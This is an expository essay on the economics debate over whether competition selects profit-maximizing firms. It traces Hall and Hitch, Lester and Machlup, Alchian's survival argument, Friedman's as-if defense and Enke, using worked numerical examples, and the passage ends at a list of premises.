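# Does competition select profit maximizers? Alchian, Friedman and the survival argument

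## The dispute over whether managers maximize profit

According to the selection argument, competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so economists can treat the survivors as maximizers. Two American economists, Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953, gave the argument its best-known forms. Neither version required managers to work out the most profitable course. That was a large part of the appeal, because economists had spent about a decade asking managers how they set prices and hired workers, and most managers had described methods quite unlike those in the textbooks.

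### Marginal cost, marginal revenue and zero profit

Suppose a workshop makes chairs. It pays 30 dollars a day for premises, tools and the use of the owner's money and time, however many chairs it makes. The first chair costs a further 20 dollars in wood and wages, the second 30, and each later chair 10 dollars more than the one before, because people have to work late and get in each other's way. These further costs are marginal costs. Marginal cost is the addition to total cost from making one more unit, and marginal revenue is the addition to sales income from selling one more. If the workshop can sell every chair at 50 dollars, its marginal revenue is always 50.

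| Chairs a day | Marginal cost | Total cost | Profit at a price of $50 | Profit at a price of $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 170 | 30 | −10 |
| 5 | 60 | 230 | 20 | −30 |

Making another chair raises profit if the chair brings in more than it costs, and lowers profit if it costs more than it brings in. So profit peaks where marginal cost has risen to equal marginal revenue, here at the fourth chair. That chair adds nothing to profit, so three chairs do as well as four. The same rule applies to a seller who must lower the price to sell more, but that seller's marginal revenue is less than the price. If the workshop could sell three chairs at 60 dollars each or four at 55, the fourth would bring in 55 dollars but take 5 off each of the other three, so its marginal revenue would be 40 dollars.

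In perfect competition, many firms sell the same product, each is too small to move the price, and newcomers can enter freely. Economic profit is what remains after all costs, including what the owner's money and labor could have earned elsewhere. At a price of 50 dollars, the workshop makes an economic profit of 30 dollars a day, so other people start making chairs and the price falls. It stops falling at 40 dollars, where any such workshop can at best break even. The owner still earns the going return, because the 30 dollars of fixed cost includes it.

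The last two columns show why this long-run result matters for the selection argument. A workshop that makes five chairs a day out of habit or pride earns 20 dollars a day when the price is 50 and can continue indefinitely, but it loses 30 dollars a day when the price is 40.

### The Oxford interviews

The first attack on this theory came from Oxford. In *Price Theory and Business Behaviour*, Hall and Hitch (1939) reported on 38 businessmen whom a group of Oxford economists had asked a set of questions and then interviewed in detail. Thirty-three were manufacturers, three were retailers and two were builders. The economists had met many of them through personal introductions, and Hall and Hitch warned that the businessmen were probably abler and more thoughtful than average. They also thought the sample was too small for its percentages to mean anything.

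Thirty of the 38 firms accepted what Hall and Hitch called the full-cost principle. A firm takes the direct cost of a unit, mostly materials and labor, then adds a percentage for overheads and a customary profit margin, often 10 percent. Twelve firms followed the principle rigidly, fifteen followed it in normal times, and three, all in textiles, believed in it but could not follow it because their trade was in a severe and unending slump. Of the other eight, one behaved more or less as the textbook describes, and four cut prices on purpose because they judged that buyers would respond strongly enough.

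Most of the businessmen thought they ought to charge full cost. Eight had something close to a moral objection to selling below cost, and one gave religious conviction among his reasons. Few could tell the interviewers how far their sales would fall if they raised the price, and many thought knowing this had little bearing on pricing anyway. They did not know what their customers would do or, where they had few rivals, what those rivals would do. Frequent price changes also annoyed salesmen, wholesalers and customers.

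Hall and Hitch concluded that a large proportion of businesses do not try to equate marginal revenue and marginal cost in the sense that economists had assumed. Prices set at full cost tended to change when wage or raw material costs changed significantly, but not when demand shifted moderately or temporarily. If full-cost pricing yielded the highest profit, it did so by accident.

Hall and Hitch gave a reason why a fixed price might be the most profitable one. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at 10 dollars. It expects that if it raises its price to 11, its rivals will not follow and its sales will drop to 70, and that if it cuts its price to 9, they will follow and it will sell only 104. Its revenue is 1,000 dollars now, 770 at the higher price and 936 at the lower. Cutting the price loses money even if the extra units cost nothing to make, and raising it loses money unless each of the 30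 units no longer sold costs more than about 7.67 dollars to make. So with a marginal cost anywhere from zero to 7.67, the firm does best to leave its price alone. Economists call this pattern of demand a kinked demand curve. It explains why the price stays at 10 dollars, but not why it was 10 dollars in the first place. Hall and Hitch fell back on full cost and the history of the industry to explain that.

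The rule of thumb can match the theory in a second way. Let *e* stand for the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Marginal revenue is then the price times (1 − 1/*e*), and setting it equal to a marginal cost of *c* gives a most profitable price of *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1). If *e* is 3, that is one and a half times marginal cost. A manager who has never heard of *e* and always adds 50 percent to direct cost charges the same price, provided that direct cost per unit is close to marginal cost. The two are often close. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, reviewed statistical studies of factories and found marginal cost roughly flat over a wide range of output. If demand falls while *e* stays the same, the most profitable price does not change, which is the stability that the Oxford economists had noticed.

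The arithmetic does not determine whether the manager adds 50 percent or 20. But the margin was less fixed by custom than the word "principle" suggests. Hall and Hitch reported that competition led firms to adjust it until similar goods sold at about the same price, and that some firms started from a customary price and altered the product's quality until its cost fitted. Heflebower pointed out that demand affected price through the margin, whether or not anyone in the firm described it that way.

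Heflebower also criticized the evidence, writing that so much debate had rarely followed from such meager support. A later survey by C. C. Saxton found that 36 of 50 British firms based their prices on standard or estimated costs, but the answers about demand varied so much that Saxton did not tabulate them. Full-length studies of single industries often found no full-cost pricing. It did not appear as the explanation of prices in newsprint, Pacific coast oil refining or farm machinery, though work on metal containers gave it some support. General Motors computed an elaborate cost-plus "standard price", but the price it finally quoted was generally below that standard and only occasionally above it.

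### Lester's employers and Machlup's driver

The American round of the dispute began in March 1946 with a paper on wages and employment, *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems* (Lester, 1946). According to marginal analysis, a firm hires until the last worker adds no more to revenue than the wage, so it employs fewer people if the wage rises. Richard Lester, a labor economist, had mailed questions to manufacturers in the southern United States. They said that demand for their products mattered far more than wage rates in deciding how many people they employed. If wages rose, they said, they would look for better methods, labor-saving machinery and more sales before cutting output.

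Those answers are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. A manager who hires to fill current orders can truthfully say that orders determine employment, even though wages affect orders through the product's price. And labor-saving machinery lets a firm produce the same output with fewer workers, which is one of the responses the theory predicts.

Lester's second line of evidence came from minimum wages, where he found no sign of the expected job losses. This evidence did not depend on managers' opinions, but it was hard to interpret because employment changes for many reasons at once. James Francis McCarley, in a later thesis on minimum wages, described the same dispute over studies by the US Department of Labor. Some economists read those studies as showing that increases in the minimum had negligible or even positive effects on employment. Critics objected that the studies did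 not account for other changes at the time and used inadequate statistics. McCarley added that independent investigators often made the same mistakes.

Fritz Machlup replied to Lester in September 1946 and returned to the dispute twenty years later in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup 1967). He thought the best-remembered part of his reply was an analogy with a driver overtaking a truck on a highway. A theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration still available. The driver calculates none of this; he "sizes up" the situation and goes. Machlup therefore thought that critics had not refuted the theory of the firm by showing that businessmen could not calculate marginal cost, because the theory did not require them to calculate it.

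George Stigler took Machlup's side. He had argued in June 1946 that a minimum wage above the competitive level reduces employment, and he attacked Lester's article directly in March 1947. Lester's rejoinder came out the same month. Neither side persuaded the other. In 1967 Machlup called the result a draw, because the textbooks still taught marginal analysis while the journals kept reporting research on alternatives.

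By then he had also narrowed what he was defending. He said the theory can predict how the price of cotton textiles will respond to a rise in wages, but not what the textiles will cost or what a particular corporation will charge. Similarly, a theory of driving can predict that fog will slow traffic without predicting that Mr. X will slow down. The firm in such a theory is only a "theoretical link" between a change in conditions and a change in prices. He gave the example of a higher import duty. One vice president may want to raise prices and another to raise output, but their compromise will probably go in the direction that profit maximization implies.

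This approach works best when there are many firms, because their individual oddities average out. Machlup acknowledged this. Comparing firms to cars, he wrote that when few are on the road, one has to study the drivers. He thereby conceded a good deal to the Oxford economists, because half of the firms in their sample (19 of 38) sold distinctive products and had few rivals, whose reactions they had to consider.

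### What managers say, how they decide, what firms do

Much of the dispute came from treating answers to one question as answers to another. There were three questions: how managers describe their pricing, what steps they actually go through when they decide, and what their firms do. The surveys mostly recorded managers' descriptions, which may also reflect what they think is respectable. Economists' predictions are mostly about what firms do, which can be observed in prices, output and employment.

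What managers believe or understand can differ widely from what they do. One textile firm in the Oxford sample said it ought to charge full cost but would go out of business if it did, because others were selling for less. A count of opinions would list that firm as supporting the full-cost principle, even though its prices followed the market. In a thesis on entrepreneurs, Williams (1970) found no evidence of an explicit understanding of marginal analysis, but many of the entrepreneurs had worked out a cruder version of their own. They tried to balance the cost of one more order against the revenue it would bring in, and so reached a rough optimum, though often slowly.

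Opinions differed on whether better interviews could close such gaps. Masaji Miyasaka, in *A Study of Full Cost Principle*, a Japanese translation of the Oxford article with his own introduction, held that the depth of the interviews mattered more than the small number of firms. He has a point, since detailed questioning revealed the textile firm's predicament. But Heflebower made the stronger argument. He complained that researchers accepted businessmen's statements without checking them against conduct, and asked about cost and demand apart from the particular market in which managers meet them. A deeper interview gives a better account of how a manager decides, but it cannot show whether the resulting price was the most profitable one available, because the manager usually does not know that either.

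Questionnaires do count against the version of the theory in which managers consciously equate marginal cost and marginal revenue, and by 1950 that version was hard to defend. The obvious fallback, that managers do this without knowing it, had a problem too. Machlup's 1946 article had spoken of magnitudes "perceived or fancied" by businessmen, and if marginal cost is whatever the manager fancies it to be, hardly any decision could count as a mistake. (He apologized for the sentence in 1967 because it suggested that the theory was about real businessmen whom one could interview.) Calling the firm a theoretical link avoids this problem but does not explain why a link with no resemblance to real firms should lead to correct predictions.

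The driver analogy contains part of an answer. People can rely on drivers to judge a gap fairly well partly because those who judge badly crash. If losses do the same to firms, an economist can predict what the surviving firms will be like without studying their managers' reasoning or surveying them about it. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, later dismissed such surveys because he held that only comparing predictions with experience tests a theory. Alchian had already answered Lester in 1950 by attributing the choice to the market rather than the manager, since the market keeps the firms that actually earned a profit, whatever their managers were trying to do.

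## Alchian's argument that survival requires positive profit

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* begins with the one attack on profit maximization that Alchian considered really damaging. The econometrician Gerhard Tintner had argued in the early 1940s that the phrase makes no sense when the future is uncertain. Suppose the owner of a chair workshop can keep making a plain chair, which will earn either 10,000 or 30,000 dollars next year, or switch to a new design, which will either lose 40,000 or earn 100,000. For each chair, the two outcomes are equally likely. The new design will be the more profitable choice only if it sells, and the owner has to choose before finding out, so "maximize profit" does not tell the owner which chair to make.

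In Tintner's terms, each action has a distribution of possible outcomes, and the distributions overlap. The instruction to maximize profit would identify the better of two actions only if the worst outcome of one beat the best outcome of the other. Alchian therefore separated two ideas that economists had confused. It makes sense to speak afterward of the largest profit a firm could have earned, but he thought profit maximization was meaningless as a rule for choosing among actions beforehand.

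An owner could go by the average profit, which is 20,000 dollars for the plain chair and 30,000 for the new design. Alchian objected that the average ignores how widely the outcomes spread. This objection is weaker than he made it sound, because an owner who decides to go by the average can use the instruction to choose a design. But the concept of profit gives an owner no reason to go by the average when a loss of 40,000 dollars would close the workshop. The owner would also have to know the probabilities. Alchian counted both poor foresight and people's inability to solve problems with many variables as sources of uncertainty.

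He had run into overlapping outcomes in his own work. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traced the article to Alchian's years at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. There he tested a standard formula for predicting how much labor an aircraft would take to build, using records of 22 types of plane from the Second World War. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were off by 25 percent on average. Alchian concluded in 1949 that planners could not choose reliably between two programs unless the programs differed by more than the prediction error. If one program is predicted to cost 100 million dollars and another 110 million, a planner using that formula cannot be sure which will cost less.

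### Positive profit, measured against actual rivals

An owner who cannot identify the most profitable action still ends the year with a profit or a loss. Alchian built his theory on that result, arguing that firms that realize positive profits survive and those that suffer losses disappear. He called positive profit a weaker requirement than maximum profit and regretted that economists had confused the two.

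How much weaker it is depends on a firm's rivals. The chair workshop described earlier spends 230 dollars a day to make five chairs, so it breaks even at a price of 46. If every workshop makes five chairs out of habit, newcomers with the same habit stop entering once the price falls to 46, and all the workshops can stay in business. A workshop that made three chairs would earn 18 dollars a day at that price, but nobody has tried it. Once somebody does, and grows or attracts imitators, the price falls further and the five-chair workshops begin to lose money. Alchian compared this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. He wrote that there would be profits "even in a world of stupid men", because a firm's success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors.

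At 40 dollars, the long-run price under perfect competition, a workshop survives only if it maximizes profit. Alchian acknowledged that economists could make the two requirements coincide in this way, but he thought that doing so hid an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". The example supports his view. The price reaches 40 only if some workshops have already found the best output, so anyone who assumes that price is assuming part of what the selection argument is supposed to explain.

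Luck also matters more under this criterion than it would if managers could foresee results. Suppose 50 workshops choose the plain chair and 50 choose the new design, and each workshop's luck is independent of the others'. About 25 of the workshops that chose the new design will earn 100,000 dollars, and about 25 will lose 40,000. Someone who studied only the most profitable workshops would see only workshops that had taken the risk. Alchian wrote that the greater the uncertainty, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people instead of careful ones.

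### Travelers from Chicago and coin-tossing Parisians

Alchian temporarily removed foresight and motive from his model to see how much selection could do without help from managers. In his example, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago, picking their roads at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be traveling after the others have run out of gas, even though no traveler chose the road for that reason. An onlooker might call the ones still moving wise or efficient. If the stations move to another road, some of the stranded travelers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed roads.

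Alchian described this as the environment "adopting" travelers rather than travelers adapting to the environment. His other example was plants that seem to seek the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. A changed population looks much the same either way, so an economist who sees only the survivors cannot tell whether firms changed their behavior or different firms took their place.

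The economist's prediction requires that the economist know where the gasoline is and that somebody have taken that road. Alchian thought real economies met both conditions, but the second is harder to meet than his examples suggest. He pointed out that if enough people bet at random at a racetrack, somebody will pick the winner of all eight races. With eight horses in each race, only about one random bettor in 17 million would do so. Similarly, a way of running a firm that depends on getting many separate choices right at once may never appear among the few hundred firms in a trade.

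Alchian argued that luck could explain even firms that have lasted for generations. He illustrated this with a game taken from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. According to Alchian, "a hundred-odd pairs" would still be playing after ten years, and "a dozen or so" after a thousand if the players left the game to their heirs.

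In *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, Bru, Bru and Chung (2009) explained the mathematics behind the game. If one player leads by *m* after *N* tosses, the chance that the two have never been level since the start is *m*/*N*. The chance that a pair is still playing is therefore the average lead over all possible sequences of *N* tosses, divided by *N*. For an even number of tosses, this equals the chance that two people who never stop playing are exactly level at toss *N*, which is about √(2/(π*N*)). After four tosses the exact chance is 6 in 16, or 0.375, and the formula gives 0.399. The approximation improves as *N* grows.

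If the Parisians play 365 days a year, each pair makes about 10.5 million tosses a year, and the million pairs dwindle as follows.

| Time played | Tosses per pair | Pairs still playing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28,800 | 4,702 |
| 1 year | 10.5 million | 246 |
| 10 years | 105 million | 78 |
| 100 years | 1.05 billion | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 billion | 8 |

Alchian's figures are somewhat higher, possibly because he used a rougher formula. As Bru and colleagues recount, Borel put the chance of no return to equality at around 1 in 1,000 for a million tosses, which is 1/√*N*. With that formula, 98 pairs remain after ten years and 10 after a thousand, or 108 and 11 if the players play only 300 days a year. The difference does not affect Alchian's argument.

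Alchian held that a firm's survival for a hundred years tells us nothing about the role of luck unless we know how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. In Borel's game, 25 of a million pairs last a century without any skill. If only 100 pairs started, the chance that any would last a century would be about 1 in 400, so a pair that did would be good evidence of something besides luck. But if those 100 pairs tossed once a month instead of once a second, we would expect about two to last a century by luck alone.

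Old firms may also fail less often than young ones without being better. In the game, the number of pairs halves whenever the playing time quadruples, so a pair that has played for ten years has an even chance of playing for thirty more, while a new pair has an even chance of finishing on its second toss. The old pairs are safer because the leader in a pair that survives ten years is on average almost 13,000 tosses ahead, and losing that lead takes a very long run of bad luck. A firm that built up reserves in a few lucky early years would have the same protection.

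Borel's game has no good or bad players, so it shows only that luck could produce long-lived firms, not that it produced the ones that exist. Alchian did not claim that it had. He even remarked that someone might argue that the real world has fewer old firms than luck alone could produce.

### A wage increase to which no employer responds

Alchian then turned to the question Lester had put to manufacturers. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says that he does not adjust his labor force. Alchian argued that the average amount of labor per unit of capital would still fall, because firms that happened to use less labor would now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving.

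An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A trade has 100 firms, each of which makes 100 units a day. Half are labor-heavy, with 10 workers and 5 machines, and half are machine-heavy, with 6 workers and 10 machines. A machine costs 80 dollars a day. At a wage of 100 dollars a day, both kinds of firm spend 1,400 dollars a day. When the wage rises to 120, the labor-heavy firms spend 1,600 and the machine-heavy firms 1,520. If the price of a unit settles at 15.60 dollars, a labor-heavy firm loses 40 dollars a day and a machine-heavy firm earns 40. If half of the labor-heavy firms then close and the same number of new machine-heavy firms replace them, the trade makes as many units as before with 700 workers instead of 800. The number of workers per machine falls from 1.07 to 0.8, although no firm has changed its own mix of workers and machines.

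Alchian concluded that questionnaires like Lester's could not test the theory. But under his explanation, firms take time to close, so a researcher who counted jobs soon after a wage increase might find no change, and a defender of the theory could always reply that the closures were still to come. The explanation also requires both kinds of firm to exist before the wage increase. If all 100 firms had been labor-heavy, the price would have had to rise to 16 dollars to keep them in business, and the number of workers per machine would not have changed.

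He gave a related warning himself, that how far economists can trust their predictions about higher taxes or minimum wages depends on how close firms were to the best arrangement before the change. In the example, the two kinds of firm had equal costs at the old wage. If the labor-heavy firms had started out more than 80 dollars a day cheaper, they would still have been cheaper at the new wage, and the machine-heavy firms would have kept shrinking, only more slowly. Observers would have seen the number of workers per machine rise, even though the wage increase had the predicted effect of keeping that number lower than it would otherwise have been.

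### Imitation, accidental innovation and trial and error

Alchian did not believe that managers behave like his random travelers. In the second half of the paper, he assumed that they pursue profits but don't know in advance which actions will bring them. They can, for example, copy firms that have done well. A practice can then spread without any firm closing, and probably much faster than through closures alone.

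Alchian explained many business conventions in this way, including the customary markup, following a competitor's price, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising policy. He regarded them as practices that had succeeded in the past and then become rules, though they look irrational to an economist who expects managers to calculate. The customary 10 percent margin in the Oxford interviews would be one example. He denied that such rules could guarantee a profit. A firm can set a price that covers its full cost at the sales it expects, but its customers decide how much it sells. He compared trying to guarantee a profit through pricing to trying to control a car's speed by setting the speedometer needle by hand.

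Imitation also protects managers from blame, because a failure looks more excusable when the manager followed the usual rule. When conditions change, though, success may depend on dropping the rule at the right time. Managers who drop it become known as innovators if they succeed and as reckless if they fail, even if their reasons were equally good. Alchian added that some people innovate by accident, when they copy another firm imperfectly and end up with a profitable feature that the original lacked. Other firms then copy the feature.

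However, imitation is a less reliable guide to what works than Alchian's account of survival might suggest. High costs hurt a firm whether or not anyone understands them, but managers can copy only what they notice. In Borel's game, the players still playing after ten years would have habits that others could copy, such as using a favorite coin or flicking the thumb a certain way, but none of those habits would have helped. The more success depends on luck, the more often managers will copy irrelevant habits.

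Managers can also experiment, keeping changes that raise profit and dropping those that lower it. Economists had often assumed that this trial and error would eventually lead a firm to maximum profit. Alchian said this requires two conditions. The firm must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, which means comparing its result with those of other possible actions. It must also be able to reach maximum profit through changes that each raise profit.

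He illustrated the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upward, the grasshopper can reach the top of the rock it is on. It may never reach the top of the mound, because it might first have to climb down for a while or hop to another rock. A bakery that sells bread over the counter might be in the same position. It can find its best opening hours and price by small steps, but it might earn far more by supplying supermarkets, which would mean buying new ovens and losing money for two years.

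A changing environment undermines the first condition too. If a bakery raises its price in the same month that a competitor closes, it cannot tell how the higher price affected its profit. Alchian thought that a firm in such a world learns little more than whether its situation is tolerable, and that trial and error then "becomes survival or death". Firms try many things and some work, but no single firm finds the best one by searching. He thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against real firms meeting the two conditions, though he admitted that he could not prove they don't.

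### What an economist can predict

Alchian thought economists could predict which kinds of firm would become more common after a change in conditions, without predicting that any particular firm would change. The prediction concerns what he called the representative firm, a set of averages that describes the whole population and may match no actual firm. Economists can use the same reasoning to explain the past, by identifying which characteristics helped firms survive, whether or not the owners knew it.

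Alchian said that this kind of prediction is statistical. He noted that his argument resembles statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the pressure of a gas by the random motion of its molecules without following any one of them. Levallois argues that the paper's logic came from this physics and that the biology was secondary. When Edith Penrose criticized the biological analogy, Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on it. The comparison with a gas explains why the average behavior of firms can be predictable when individual behavior is not, but it gives no reason to expect the average to be close to the most profitable behavior.

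Alchian wrote that survival conditions "may push" the surviving firms toward an optimum that nobody can know beforehand. But he declined to claim that they would reach it, and said that an economist who argued for such convergence might be "pushing his luck too far". He reasoned that the prevalence of a practice depends on both the probability that firms try it and the probability that they survive if they do. Suppose 90 of 100 new firms adopt a mediocre practice and 10 adopt a better one. Each year, 30 percent of the firms with the mediocre practice survive, as do 80 percent of those with the better one. After a year, 27 firms with the mediocre practice and 8 with the better one remain. The better practice has risen from 10 percent of firms to 23 percent, as an economist could have predicted, but most of the survivors still use the less profitable one. If another 90 and 10 newcomers arrive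 every year, the better practice never accounts for more than 28 percent of the firms that start a year. Selection also cannot favor a still better practice that no firm has tried.

Many summaries give Alchian a stronger conclusion than he drew. In his encyclopedia entry at Econlib, an economics website, David Henderson first credits Alchian with the claim that surviving firms will have come close to maximizing profit, then infers that the firms we observe "will have maximized profits". Even Levallois, who quotes the paper at length, says that in its solution industries come to consist only of maximizing firms. In Alchian's paper, however, a firm can survive by earning a profit against mediocre rivals. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (2014), Manne and Zywicki make the more modest claim that markets adopt the firms that best fit their environment, so economists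 can model firms as if they behaved rationally. In a footnote, Alchian allowed readers to use his argument similarly, to explain why models that assume certainty might predict well, but he also reminded them of the dangers.

Economists had come to use the name "Alchian thesis" for the doctrine that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, pointed out that Alchian had carefully rejected this doctrine. Kay blamed the mistake mainly on readers who had accepted Friedman's interpretation of Alchian's paper without checking what Alchian wrote. Rosolino Candela, in an essay at Econlib, agrees about Friedman's influence and traces the label to a 1980 book by Mark Blaug. But he also notes that Friedman, who had encouraged the publication of Alchian's paper, repeated one of its main points in a footnote, that uncertainty prevents firms from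 deliberately maximizing profits in advance.

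## Friedman's as-if defense and the premises it needs

In the same footnote, Friedman suggested a way around the difficulty. A firm can choose among probability distributions of receipts if it can rank them. He said the firm maximizes "expected returns", a term he meant to cover both average money and average utility, the second of which allows for an owner who dislikes risk. The owner choosing between two chairs would pick the new design to maximize average money, but a cautious owner maximizing average utility could pick the plain chair. An economist who does not know how cautious the owner is therefore cannot say which choice maximizes expected returns. Expected profit, the average in money, is the same for every owner who faces the same odds, so it always favors the same choice.

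### Falling balls, leaves and billiard players

Most of *The Methodology of Positive Economics* is about how to test a theory. One of its examples is the formula for the distance a body falls, *s* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is exact only in a vacuum, but it works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The air pressure is 15 pounds per square inch in both cases, so nobody could tell from the pressure alone which object the formula fits. Friedman concluded that economists, too, should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions look.

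He then made up the hypothesis that a tree's leaves are positioned as if each one tried to get as much sunlight as it could, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. The hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, but less so where something shades that side. Leaves know no physics and cannot move from place to place, but Friedman thought this did not count against the hypothesis, because it concerns only where the leaves are.

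The billiard player example comes from an earlier article that Friedman wrote with the statistician Leonard Savage. They argued that we could predict an expert's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel and could calculate them instantly. We don't believe that he does this, but we do believe that he would not be an expert unless he could somehow reach nearly the same result. If asked how he does it, he may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Friedman thought this answer was about as informative as a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost.

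Friedman called it "only a short step" from these examples to the claim that, under a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and carried each activity to the point where marginal cost equals marginal revenue.

### Prediction and explanation

The three examples use "as if" in different ways. *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki's close reading of the essay, distinguishes two of these uses. Someone who says that a ball falls as if in a vacuum describes a real force, gravity, and pretends that nothing else acts on the ball, whereas someone who says that leaves behave as if they seek sunlight pretends that the force itself exists.

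Firms could resemble either example. If a manager wants both profit and a quiet life, the profit motive is real, and the economist pretends only that the other motive is absent. If a manager sets prices purely out of habit, the pursuit of profit is a fiction, like the leaves' pursuit of sunlight, and something else has to explain why the predictions are correct.

This matters for knowing where the predictions will fail. Suppose the theory predicts bread prices well in a city with a hundred bakeries, and an economist wants to apply it to a remote town with only one. If it works in the city because bakers want profit, it should also work in the town. If it works because bakeries with bad habits close, it may fail in the town, where the baker has no rival to lose customers to. Successful predictions in cities cannot show which explanation is right.

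Friedman did not dismiss explanation. He preferred the botanical account, in which leaves grow better where there is more sun, to his own made-up hypothesis. He did so because the botanical account belongs to a more general theory with more implications that could turn out false. He also held that any hypothesis must specify the circumstances in which it works, though he admitted he did not know those circumstances in the case of the leaves.

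Friedman thought economists could predict the effect of a higher cigarette tax on prices broadly correctly by treating the manufacturers as if they were in perfect competition. The same approach would have failed for price controls during the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have produced less, but production rose substantially. Friedman attributed this to each firm's wish to protect its market share and brand. Such a firm may still be maximizing its profit over many years, so the episode counts against perfect competition more than against profit maximization. It also shows that a defender of maximization can easily accommodate an awkward result by changing the period over which the firm is supposed to maximize.

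### Three kinds of support

Friedman thought hypotheses should be judged by their predictions, but he also gave two kinds of evidence for the hypothesis that firms act as if they maximize returns. One was natural selection. He allowed that the immediate cause of a firm's behavior could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Whenever that behavior happened to be consistent with maximizing returns, the firm would prosper and gain resources to expand. Otherwise it would tend to lose resources and could keep going only through "the addition of resources from outside". Given this process, he thought economists could accept the hypothesis largely because it summarized the conditions for survival.

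The passage makes the hypothesis plausible, but it does not justify the step from surviving to maximizing profits. A firm can stay in business without maximizing if its rivals do no better, as the example of the five-chair workshops showed.

Friedman considered the profit-maximization hypothesis's record in use to be more important evidence than selection. Economists had applied the hypothesis to countless specific problems, he wrote, and its implications had repeatedly gone uncontradicted. He did not list these applications, saying the evidence was hard to document because it was scattered through memorandums, articles and monographs, most of which had other purposes. As indirect evidence, he cited economists' long use of the hypothesis and the lack of any coherent, widely accepted alternative.

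That is itself a survival argument, with theories in place of firms, and Alchian's point about the race applies to it. A theory that outlasts its rivals is probably better than they are, but it may still be inaccurate, and economists may keep it because it is easy to calculate with. As an example of how loosely Friedman compared theories, Mäki notes that he rejected Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition, in which firms sell similar but not identical products, without showing that it predicted worse than the alternatives. Friedman's main complaint was that economists could not use it to analyze an industry as a whole.

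The record also contained apparent contradictions. Friedman noted that Lester had cited the response of employment to changes in the minimum wage and to the Papen plan, a German recovery program of 1932, as cases that did not fit the theory. Of the other papers Friedman listed from the dispute, only Stigler's short comment mentioned this evidence. Friedman was right that this was the relevant kind of evidence and that economists had neglected it, but because of that neglect they could not easily say how often the theory had failed.

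### Enke's stronger conclusion

Stephen Enke published his own version of the selection argument in 1951. According to Levallois, Alchian's version began as classroom remarks on Lester and Machlup that Alchian thought too obvious to publish, but Enke, a colleague, urged him to write them up.

Enke argued in "On Maximizing Profits" that, in the long run, active competition would leave only firms that had "managed, almost or completely, to optimize their position", whether through luck or skill (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Only these firms would earn normal profit, the going return on the owner's money and time, which a firm needs to survive. Economists could then predict aggregate results as if every firm knew how to maximize long-run profit. Enke excluded isolated monopolies, which no rival can undercut.

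The chair workshops show how this would happen. A workshop that makes one chair a day needs a price of 50 dollars to break even. One that makes five needs 46, one that makes four needs 42.50, and those that make two or three need 40. As long as some workshops can profit, they expand or newcomers copy them, and the price falls. The one-chair workshops close first, followed by the five-chair and then the four-chair workshops. At 40 dollars, every workshop still in business is maximizing its profit. But if nobody tries making two or three chairs, the price stops falling at 42.50.

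Luo's (2009) formal model in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* supports Enke under certain conditions. One new firm enters in each period, whether or not there is profit to earn. It draws its output, costs and demand at random, never changes them, and leaves once its accumulated profit turns negative. For any margin of error and any probability below one, if firms are small enough and entry is cheap enough, there is a date after which, with at least that probability, all surviving firms are within that margin of their most profitable output.

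Two details of the model limit what it shows about real industries. First, every newcomer has some chance of being close to the best possible firm, so such firms are sure to turn up eventually, but this could take a very long time. If one newcomer arrives each month and one in 10,000 is good enough, the average wait for the first good one is 833 years. Second, the survivors have nearly the best technology and the most favorable demand, so a firm with poor technology eventually closes even if it maximizes profit.

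The three economists concluded different things.

| | Which firms survive | Under what conditions | What economists can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchian | Those that earn a positive profit against their actual rivals | An uncertain future, with or without purposeful managers | Which kinds of firm become more common after a change |
| Enke | Those at or near their most profitable position | Active competition and a long enough time | Aggregate results, as if every firm maximized long-run profit |
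| Friedman | Those that behave consistently with maximizing expected returns | "A wide range of circumstances", without resources from outside | What individual firms do, and so how markets respond |

*Special Issue Introduction*, an editorial on evolutionary research into business strategy, calls Alchian's formulation much milder than Friedman's. That is fair, although Friedman was more cautious than many summaries suggest. He wrote that selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis and that a firm's behavior had to approximate maximization. Unlike Enke, he did not say how strong competition had to be or how long selection would take.

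### Six premises

The economist Sidney Winter began to work out the necessary conditions in 1964. To get from competition to profit-maximizing firms, the selection argument needs six premises:

1. Some of the firms already behave in the way that maximizes profit.
2. Each firm's behavior persists.
3. Profit governs which firms grow and which close.
4. The same behavior stays the most profitable as the market changes.
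5. Survival depends on expected profit and not on something else.
6. Selection works faster than conditions change.

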